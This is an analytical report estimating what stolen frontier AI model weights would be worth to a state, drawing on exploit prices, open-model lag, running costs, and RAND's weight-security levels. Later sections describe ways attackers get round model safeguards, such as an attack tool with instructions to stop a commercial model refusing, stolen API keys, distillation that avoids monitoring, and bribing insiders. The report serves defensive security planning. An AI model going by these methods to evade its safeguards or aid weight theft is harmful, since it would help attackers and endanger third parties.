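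Paragon, an Israeli company, sold for more. Its main product, Graphite, breaks into messaging applications such as WhatsApp and Signal. The American investment firm AE Industrial Partners paid $500 million, with up to $400 million more if the company met its targets, according to Calcalist's *Spyware startup Paragon acquired for up to $900M by investment firm AE*. Globes' *US private equity firm AE to buy cyberattack co Paragon* put the initial payment at $450 million, and AE declined to comment when The Record asked about the difference. Globes also reported that a fifth of the initial payment would go to Paragon's 400 employees, an average of $225,000 each. AE was buying an experienced workforce and a product that customers already used, neither of which a thief would get by copying a model.

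NSO Group's sale in 2025 shows how little a company that can make exploits may sell for when its business is in trouble. Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* valued the deal at several tens of millions of dollars. NSO confirmed an investment of that size for a controlling stake but did not disclose a valuation for the whole company, according to SiliconANGLE's *US investor consortium buys controlling stake in spyware developer NSO Group* (2025). NSO had earlier borrowed roughly $500 million. Buying control of a company costs less when it is in debt, so the price does not measure what NSO's exploits were worth.

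### What a human team would cost

A state could also hire people to do the model's work. Judging by Trenchant's running costs, this would probably cost at most about $18 million for half a year, and that sum would pay for far more than exploit writing. According to Lawfare, TechCrunch reported that the company had separate teams for different products, including one for Google's Chrome browser. Maintaining access to many platforms at once therefore takes many specialists.

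RAND's labour estimate of about $30,000 per exploit, which leaves out failed searches, gives a much lower figure. Maintaining access to ten platforms for six months takes 20 chains if each lasts six months. At three exploits per chain, that is 60 exploits and $1.8 million. The true cost would be higher today because salaries have risen and phones are harder to attack.

A state that can recruit such a team should not value the model at more than the team would cost for the same output. Many states struggle to recruit one. A government that starts hiring in January may still have no working team by June, when a stolen model could already have produced most of its benefit. The model is therefore worth more to a state that has a few experts to guide it but cannot find others than to a state that already employs hundreds.

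### How quickly open models catch up

The main alternative to a stolen model is an openly released, or open-weight, model. The UK's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It tested them on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks that took many steps to break into. The best open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

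The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares the model's security skills to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a different index to the newer GLM 5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

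Lbath and colleagues also measured the delay between the first system that could find and confirm flaws in real software without human help and the first open-weight system that could. The delay was about 10 months for systems whose reports were mostly right and about 14 months for systems as accurate as experts. The researchers regard both figures as upper limits, since an open-weight model may have had the ability for months before anyone documented it.

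The table converts each lag into the value of ten platforms, using the middle estimate of $970,000 per platform per year.

| Comparison | Lag | Value of ten platforms over that time |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | $3.2 million |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | $3.2–5.7 million |
| AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months | $4.0 million |
| Barry, GLM 5.3 | 6–7 months | $4.9–5.7 million |
| Lbath and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | 8 months | $6.5 million |
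| Lbath and colleagues, real software | 10–14 months | $8.1–11.3 million |

Measures of general ability can understate closed models' lead on security tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months overall in the first part of 2026, compared with six or seven months on security tasks in October.

The date of the theft matters too. *How far behind are open models* describes the usual measurement as backward-looking, because it counts back from a new open model to the first closed model that did as well. A thief needs to know how long the stolen model will stay ahead after the theft. If the total lag is six months, someone who copies the weights three months after release has three months left, while someone who copies them two months before release has eight.

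Uren (2026) argued in June 2026 that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos Preview moot. For a state considering stealing the model, that was slightly premature, because the best open model that month matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was far worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. GLM 5.3 did not arrive until August. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that releasing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have accelerated attacks without causing a step change, partly because little visible damage followed the release of GLM 5.3. Secret spying would not show up in that evidence, but his argument is consistent with a model whose main value to an attacker is a few months' head start.

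A state could also rent a good model under a false name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that some sceptics considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a par with Mythos Preview across a range of security benchmarks. If a rented or open model could maintain access to three of the ten platforms, the stolen one would add only the other seven. But renting would not suit the most secret operations.

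Each new closed model renews the lead. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the closed model it matched had done so. A thief who wanted to stay ahead for two years would therefore need to steal several models or keep access to the developer's systems.

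### What it costs to run the model

The developer's prices per token, a piece of text that the model reads or writes, give a rough idea of the computing bill. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written after free credits ran out. That is five times the rate that Pesoli and colleagues give for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI paid about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6, so a similar run with Mythos Preview would cost around $425. A thousand such runs would cost $425,000, and ten thousand would cost $4.25 million, which is more than the low estimate of what ten chains are worth.

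A single success can look much cheaper. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes a difficult exploit that GPT-5.2 wrote in just over three hours for about $50. Heelan was running four agents at once, so the true cost was closer to $150. The target, a small program called QuickJS, is also at least ten times simpler than the equivalent part of Chrome or Firefox.

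A thief would pay for its own computers instead of these fees. Suppose it bought ten $400,000 servers that last four years. Using them for half a year would cost $500,000 if it had other work for them afterwards, but the full $4 million if it did not. It might also run the model less efficiently than the developer does. A passage quoted on Interconnects describes current models as complex systems that need tools and infrastructure as well as weights.

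People must also check the model's reports and make the exploits reliable. The earlier estimate of $20,000 to $470,000 per usable exploit, with a central estimate of about $75,000, includes that work. Ten chains of three exploits each would cost $0.6 million to $14.1 million. The next table subtracts these costs from the value of ten chains over their whole lives.

| Cost of ten chains | Worth $1.9 million | Worth $4.7 million | Worth $10.2 million |
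|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 million | $1.3 million | $4.1 million | $9.6 million |
| $2.25 million | −$0.35 million | $2.5 million | $8.0 million |
| $14.1 million | −$12.2 million | −$9.4 million | −$3.9 million |

A sensible owner would stop before losing $12 million, so the negative results mean the model would be worth little for making these chains. The state might still use it against easier targets.

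### Which inputs change the answer most

The middle case assumes ten platforms, a price of $2 million, an old death rate of 0.435, a 5% discount rate and a six-month lead. With these inputs, the continuous-access method gives a value of $4.85 million before costs. The table shows how the estimate changes when one input is varied at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a chain | $500,000 to $5 million | $1.2–12.1 million |
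| Number of platforms | 2 to 20 | $1.0–9.7 million |
| Old death rate, h₀ | 0.145 to 1 | $1.95–10.5 million |
| Lead time | 4 to 14 months | $3.2–11.3 million |
| Life of a new chain, with a month to replace it | 1 month to 1 year | $2.4–4.5 million |
| Discount rate | 0 to 10% | $4.4–5.4 million |

The estimate depends most on price and the number of platforms, and both depend on which products the model can attack. The discount rate hardly matters over such a short period. More surprisingly, the old death rate matters more than the new one. The death rate buyers expected years ago determines how much yearly benefit a $2 million price implies. The new rate matters less because a model that can replace its exploits offsets much of the harm from their shorter lives.

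The estimate is $65,000 if the first four inputs are all at their low values and $122 million if they are all at their high values. Neither extreme is likely. The high one, for example, requires 20 platforms each as valuable as an iPhone, but a state gains less from each additional platform once it can reach its most important targets. Still, reporting a single figure from this method hides a very wide range.

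### Published attempts at a valuation

No published valuation appears to combine exploit prices, death rates and lead time in this way. The closest attempts use only one or two of them. Augment's *Anthropic's Mythos Just Broke Cybersecurity's Business Model*, an investment newsletter, compares a cost of $50 to $2,000 for finding a major flaw with a price of $1.5 million to $2.5 million for an iPhone zero-day. The price would be 750 to 50,000 times the cost.

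This compares the cost of one flaw with the value of a finished product. A chain of three usable exploits would cost $60,000 to $1.4 million by the estimate above, and a $2 million chain that now lasted six months would be worth $190,000 to $1.02 million. The ratio of value to cost then falls to between 0.13 and 17. Augment also says that prices have reached $20 million on criminal forums, but the best-known figure of that size is Operation Zero's public offer.

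Pesoli and colleagues choose not to infer exploit prices from what models produce, and their cost formulas do not model supply and demand. That caution is reasonable for a model that many people can use, because its output could change exploit prices. It matters less for a single thief who keeps ten exploit chains secret and sells none of them.

Development cost is another possible measure of the model's value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes them attractive to thieves. But that money pays for everything a model can do. A thief saves this cost only if they would otherwise have trained a similar model, and an intelligence agency that only wanted exploits would not have. There is also no sale price to compare with, because the report identified no confirmed theft of model weights as of December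 2025.

Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, which is far above most of these results. With a six-month lead and the middle benefit of $970,000 per platform, the state would have to keep about 206 platforms open to gain $100 million from exploits. At the high benefit of $2.1 million, it would need about 95. Ordinary use of zero-days involves far fewer platforms than either number.

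The $100 million is easier to justify if the model does other work, whose value exploit prices don't reflect. A stolen model might do a tenth of the work of GENIE's 1,870 staff beyond what the best open model could do. If so, at $150,000 a person per year, it would save the NSA $14 million in half a year, nearly three times the middle estimate for exploits. The state might also use the weights to improve its own AI models or to automate work unrelated to hacking.

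## From a dollar estimate to a security level for the weights

A developer can use the value of its model's weights to judge how hard someone will try to steal them. A rational thief will spend no more on the attempt than the value of the weights times the chance of success. If an operation has a 20% chance of success, a state that values the weights at $5 million should spend up to $1 million on it, while one that values them at $500 million could spend up to $100 million. More valuable weights therefore need protection against better-funded attackers.

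This limit is the thief's break-even point. A thief does best by stopping once another dollar of effort adds less than a dollar of expected gain, which usually happens before the break-even point. But the developer cannot know where a thief will stop, so the limit is the safer figure for planning.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 study of weight protection sorts attackers into five categories by their staff, time and money. Each category has a matching security level (SL), which describes the protection that should stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions:

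| Attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional hacker seizing an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| Criminal group, industrial spies or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading intelligence agency, standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | SL4 |
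| Top intelligence agency, highest-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

To set the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker, from 1 to 5. It generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed much more about intelligence agencies. RAND is also more cautious about SL5 than about the other levels. It says SL4 would likely stop most standard state operations, but that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones.

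The budgets understate what a state can bring to an operation. At $150,000 each, 100 specialists would cost $15 million a year, more than the $10 million budget, but a state employs these people anyway and reuses its tools. RAND gives this as a reason not to judge security by the price of an attack, such as $500,000 for a Chrome exploit. An agency that already has the exploit pays far less to use it again. Suppose an operation would cost $10 million from scratch, but the agency already has $8 million of what it needs. If the operation has a 50% chance of success, weights worth $4 million would justify spending the remaining $2 million.

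A model does not have to be exceptionally valuable to attract an operation of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 of these operations a year.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework, with the same attackers and levels, to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI models. They suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. Researchers behind the 2024 study went further in an essay for the US think tank IFP, proposing a national sprint to reach level 5. But under the framework, each developer still decides which attackers to prepare for, and a dollar estimate is one way to make that decision.

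### Placing the estimate on the scale

The middle estimate for exploits alone was $4.85 million before costs. It ranged from $1.95 million to $10.5 million depending on how long buyers had expected exploits to last, and from $65,000 to $122 million when several inputs changed together. The table converts these values into the most a thief would spend, given a chance of success between 10% and 50%.

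| Value of the weights | Most a thief should spend | Level needed |
|---|---|---|
| $65,000 | $6,500–$32,500 | SL2–SL3 |
| $1.95 million | $195,000–$975,000 | SL3 |
| $4.85 million | $485,000–$2.4 million | SL3–SL4 |
| $10.5 million | $1.05–5.25 million | SL4 |
| $122 million | $12–61 million | SL5 |

The estimate's full range covers SL2 through SL5. Without the two extremes, the choice narrows to SL3 or SL4. The difference matters because SL3 should stop criminals and insiders, while SL4 should stop most intelligence agencies.

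At a 20% chance of success, the middle estimate justifies spending $970,000, just under the $1 million boundary between SL3 and SL4. If the model could keep 11 platforms open instead of ten, the figure would rise to $1.07 million, which would call for SL4. Elsewhere on the scale, much larger errors would not change the level. At the same 20%, any value between $5 million and $50 million leads to SL4.

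Better protection also lowers a thief's chance of success. If moving to SL4 cuts that chance from 50% to 5%, the most a thief should spend to steal weights worth $10.5 million falls from $5.25 million to $525,000, which may be too little to mount the operation. But RAND's scores are for a single operation, and several states may try. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%.

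A thief also faces risks that do not appear in an operation's budget. Banerjee points out that a state's diplomatic relations would suffer if the world learned of the theft. Developers would also tighten their security, so the thief might get only one chance. A state might therefore save that chance for a better model.

### How much protection a loss justifies

The thief's budget indicates what kind of attack to expect, but not how much the owner should pay to prevent it. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out the standard model for that decision in 2002. Let L be the loss from a theft and v the chance of a theft without any extra protection, so the expected loss is vL. If spending z on protection lowers the chance to S(z), the net benefit is:

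(v − S(z)) × L − z

The best amount to spend is the point where one more dollar of protection reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That depends on how quickly protection lowers the risk. In a simple case, each dollar removes the same share of the risk that remains, so S(z) = v × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The best amount is then:

z* = ln(kvL) / k

As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. The share never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, explains that Gordon and Loeb proved this ceiling for two broad classes of risk curve.

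The table applies the formula to invented figures. The chance of theft starts at 30%, and every $5 million of spending halves it.

| Loss from a theft | Expected loss | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $3 million | $0 | 0% | 30% |
| $100 million | $30 million | $10.3 million | 34% | 7.2% |
| $1 billion | $300 million | $26.9 million | 9% | 0.7% |
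| $10 billion | $3 billion | $43.5 million | 1.5% | 0.07% |

From the second row to the last, the loss grows a hundredfold, but the optimal spending grows only about fourfold. If real protection worked like this, even a very rough estimate of the loss would give a useful budget. But it is hard to believe that spending $43.5 million could reduce a top intelligence agency's chance of success to less than one in a thousand.

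Protection is also likely to come in steps. Isolating a network, for example, may achieve little until the last outside connection is gone. Suppose an $80 million programme would eliminate a 30% risk of losing $300 million, while anything less would achieve nothing. The programme is worth buying even though it costs 89% of the $90 million expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% rule to many more curves, while Willemson and Hausken found others for which it fails.

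The model also treats v as fixed, but v tends to rise with the value of the weights because more valuable weights attract more capable thieves. Protection can also change a thief's plans, for example by leading the thief to target a rival developer with weaker security instead. This benefits the first developer but may not benefit its country.

A more basic problem is whose loss to count. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) describes L as the loss to the firm, but most of the damage from stolen weights would fall on other people. A developer still has its model after someone copies the weights, and a state that uses its copy secretly will not take any of the developer's customers. The developer might lose $10 million in reputation and investigation costs, and for a loss of that size the table gives no reason to spend anything on extra protection.

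### EternalBlue and the harm to third parties

The NSA's EternalBlue exploit could take over a Windows computer across a network without any action from the user. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used it for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit the following month.

In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking files and demanding payment. The British government estimated the cost to the National Health Service in England at £92 million. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, estimated the worldwide cost at about $4 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack.

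NotPetya followed in June. Russian military hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world. The shipping firm Maersk lost as much as $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

In 2024, Crowdfense offered $1 million for a full Windows exploit chain that needs no action from the user, so NotPetya's damage alone was about 10,000 times what a comparable exploit might have sold for. Some of that damage would have happened without EternalBlue, since NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords. Both attacks also depended on computers whose owners had not installed an available fix. But even if EternalBlue accounted for only 1% of NotPetya's damage, that would be $100 million, or 100 times the price.

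A buyer has no reason to factor harm to strangers into the price it pays. A state that stole a model for spying might avoid causing such harm, since a destructive attack attracts attention. The danger is that its tools would spread to others. EternalBlue was a spying tool until it leaked, and the Coruna iPhone kit also ended up with criminals. If stealing a model created even a 1% chance of another NotPetya, the expected harm would be $100 million, about 20 times the middle estimate of what the exploits are worth.

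Potential harm to third parties makes the weights more valuable to protect, but not more valuable to a thief. A state that values the weights at $4.85 million will still spend only about $1 million to get them. The appropriate level might therefore still be SL3 or SL4, but society would be willing to pay far more to make sure the protection worked. The developer would not bear most of the harm, so it is likely to spend too little unless a government pays for more protection or requires it.

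### Uses and losses without a market price

Brokers' customers mostly want access to other people's information. But in a war, a state may want to shut down a port or a power grid, and a flaw that only crashes machines could be enough. Mythos Preview found such a flaw in OpenBSD, but the method used here values it at zero because it gives no access. A state can also gain from a threat it never carries out, if a rival backs down because it fears an attack on its hospitals. Exploit prices don't measure the value of either use.

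Total state spending on cyber operations gives a rough idea of how much a stolen model could be worth. RAND cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. If a stolen model made these operations 5% more productive for half a year, it would be worth about $92 million at the US level of spending and $10 million to $20 million at North Korea's. The 5% is a guess. If an attempt to steal the model had a 20% chance of success, the weights would need SL5 against a state with the larger budget and SL4 against one with the smaller.

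A general-purpose model can do much more than write exploits. Banerjee suggests that a thief could remove its safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. He thinks an unreleased model would be more valuable to steal, particularly if it speeds up AI research. If a country spends $5 billion a year on AI research and the stolen model makes that work 10% more productive for six months, the gain would be $250 million, more than 50 times the middle estimate for exploits. For a model like that, the value of the exploits would hardly affect the choice of security level.

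The developer's own country also benefits from denying the model to a rival. A rival that stole the model could use it to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own government's software, which would disable exploits that other countries' agencies were using. Those agencies would lose access worth millions, even if the rival never used the model to attack anyone.

An insider may sell for a small fraction of what the owner loses. Peter Williams received at least $1.3 million for stolen components and admitted causing a loss about 27 times as large. Even if nobody would pay more than a few million dollars for a model's weights, losing them could cost the developer, or its government, more than that.

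### Why the weights may be worth less to a thief

The same theft becomes less attractive as rivals catch up. In the middle case, the model yields about $9.7 million a year but stays ahead for six months. A thief who takes the weights with three months of that lead left can gain $2.4 million. With one month left, the gain is about $800,000. At a 20% chance of success, the most the thief should spend falls from $970,000 at release to $485,000 with three months left and $160,000 with one month left.

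A state may also be able to use a good model without stealing its weights. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) reports that criminal markets sell access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%. The article relays a *Financial Times* interview with Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost $200 a month, so a 97% discount would bring the price to $6 a month. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer closes the account. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found discounts of 70% to 90%.

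Thieves also steal the digital keys that a company's software uses to access a model, and the company gets the bill. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) relays Google's finding that some victims' bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. At the earlier estimate of $425 a run for a long search with Mythos Preview, $1 million would pay for about 2,350 runs. The stolen key would have to belong to a customer with access to such a model.

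Prices for stolen AI accounts are a poor measure of what a model can do. A seller who paid nothing for the account can profit at almost any price, and the buyer may lose access the next day. Demand seems to be growing, though. Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, summarises Google's finding that these prices had more than doubled in 2026.

An intelligence agency would still prefer the weights, which it could use in private and without safeguards. But other attackers try to get around the safeguards on models they do not own. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack tool that searches for other people's unprotected models and uses them to plan break-ins. The tool includes instructions designed to stop a commercial model from refusing.

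Running an open-weight model on stolen computing power avoids the developer's monitoring. According to SiliconANGLE, Google suspects that an alleged China-linked group did this inside its victims' cloud systems. Attackers can also use distillation, which means training a new model on a better model's answers. Securing the better model's weights does not prevent this. Morris reports that some distillation campaigns against Google's models used more than 100 million prompts and thousands of fraudulent or stolen accounts.

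If these alternatives covered seven of the ten platforms, the stolen weights would be worth only about $1.5 million over six months. A thief with a 20% chance of success should then spend no more than $290,000, which is well within the range for SL3. A developer that guards its weights but neglects its customers' accounts may therefore reduce the incentive to steal the weights, but only because attackers could get much of the same value through those accounts.

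### Requirements based on capability

Developers' safety frameworks mostly test what a model can do, rather than estimate its dollar value, and require particular protections once it passes a threshold. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter security to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Since a model's most dangerous capability determines its security level, a cyber-capable model may already have strong protection for reasons unrelated to exploits.

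Thresholds have several advantages over prices. A developer can test a model against a threshold before releasing it, whereas evidence about exploit sales may take years to appear, or never appear. The developer can also define a threshold by the damage an attacker could do, so that it includes harm to third parties. Thresholds also work for uses that have no market, such as sabotage.

Somebody still has to decide how much protection each capability needs. In February 2025, Google DeepMind published a framework that recommended a RAND security level for each of its capability thresholds. For dangerous cyber capabilities, it recommended security broadly in line with SL2, which should stop an attacker with $10,000. By the middle estimate, an attacker could justify spending nearly 100 times that much to steal the weights. The estimate is rough, but SL2 would be enough only if the estimate were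 about 100 times too high. DeepMind chose that level when models were much weaker at writing exploits.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. Once anyone could download GLM 5.3, a rule based only on how well a model writes browser exploits would still have required strict protection for Mythos Preview's weights, even though a thief could get nearly the same ability for free. A developer could fix this by measuring how much a model adds to what is already available. The lead time plays a similar role in the dollar estimate.

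### What a dollar estimate can add

A threshold for the weights does not show which of a developer's other assets need the most protection. One such asset is the list of flaws a model has found but nobody has fixed. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month of Project Glasswing. If 1% of them could lead to a usable exploit worth $100,000, the list would be worth $10 million to a thief, twice the middle estimate for the weights. Both the 1% and the $100,000 are assumptions, and the list would lose value quickly as software makers released fixes. However, the list is much easier to steal than the weights. Thousands of bug reports might fit on a memory stick, while RAND notes that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice.

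Dollar figures also help estimate how much a state could offer an insider. RAND lists bribery among the attack methods, and the experts it consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. At the middle estimate, a state could pay about $2.4 million to someone with a 50% chance of delivering the weights. Suppose an engineer who earns $500,000 a year believes there is a 30% chance of being caught and losing ten years' pay. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so the bribe could tempt someone who cared only about money. If copying the weights took two such people, the state would need $3 million, which is more than it should pay. Approaching two people would also double the risk that someone would report the offer.

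The estimate can also help a developer decide when to relax its controls. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has released them. The same reasoning applies, less strictly, when someone else releases an equally good model. For example, once Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model from June on AISI's simulated networks, the cyber risk was a weaker reason for the closed model's developer to pay to protect its weights. Before relaxing its controls, the developer would need to check that the open model was equally good at other attacks and that none of the closed model's other capabilities required the protection.

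A precise estimate can give a false impression of certainty. A manager might cite the $4.85 million figure to reject a $20 million security programme, forgetting that it omits wars, AI research and harm to strangers. People also tend to stay close to the first number they see, even when they know it is unreliable.

The reply is that a developer who refuses to estimate a value still makes an implicit one by choosing a level. If a theft has a 20% chance of success, the attacker budgets imply a maximum value for each level:

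| Level chosen | Sufficient if no thief values the weights above |
|---|---|
| SL2 | $50,000 |
| SL3 | $5 million |
| SL4 | $50 million |
| SL5 | $5 billion |

A developer that keeps its weights at SL2 is behaving as if no state would gain more than $50,000 from them. Its staff can argue about whether that is plausible, and about inputs such as the number of platforms or the length of the lead. Those arguments are easier to settle than a general disagreement about whether the model is dangerous, because new evidence, such as an exploit sale or the release of an open model, can change an input. The developer can guard against the manager's mistake by treating the figure as the value of the exploits alone and listing next to it the harms and uses it has not priced.
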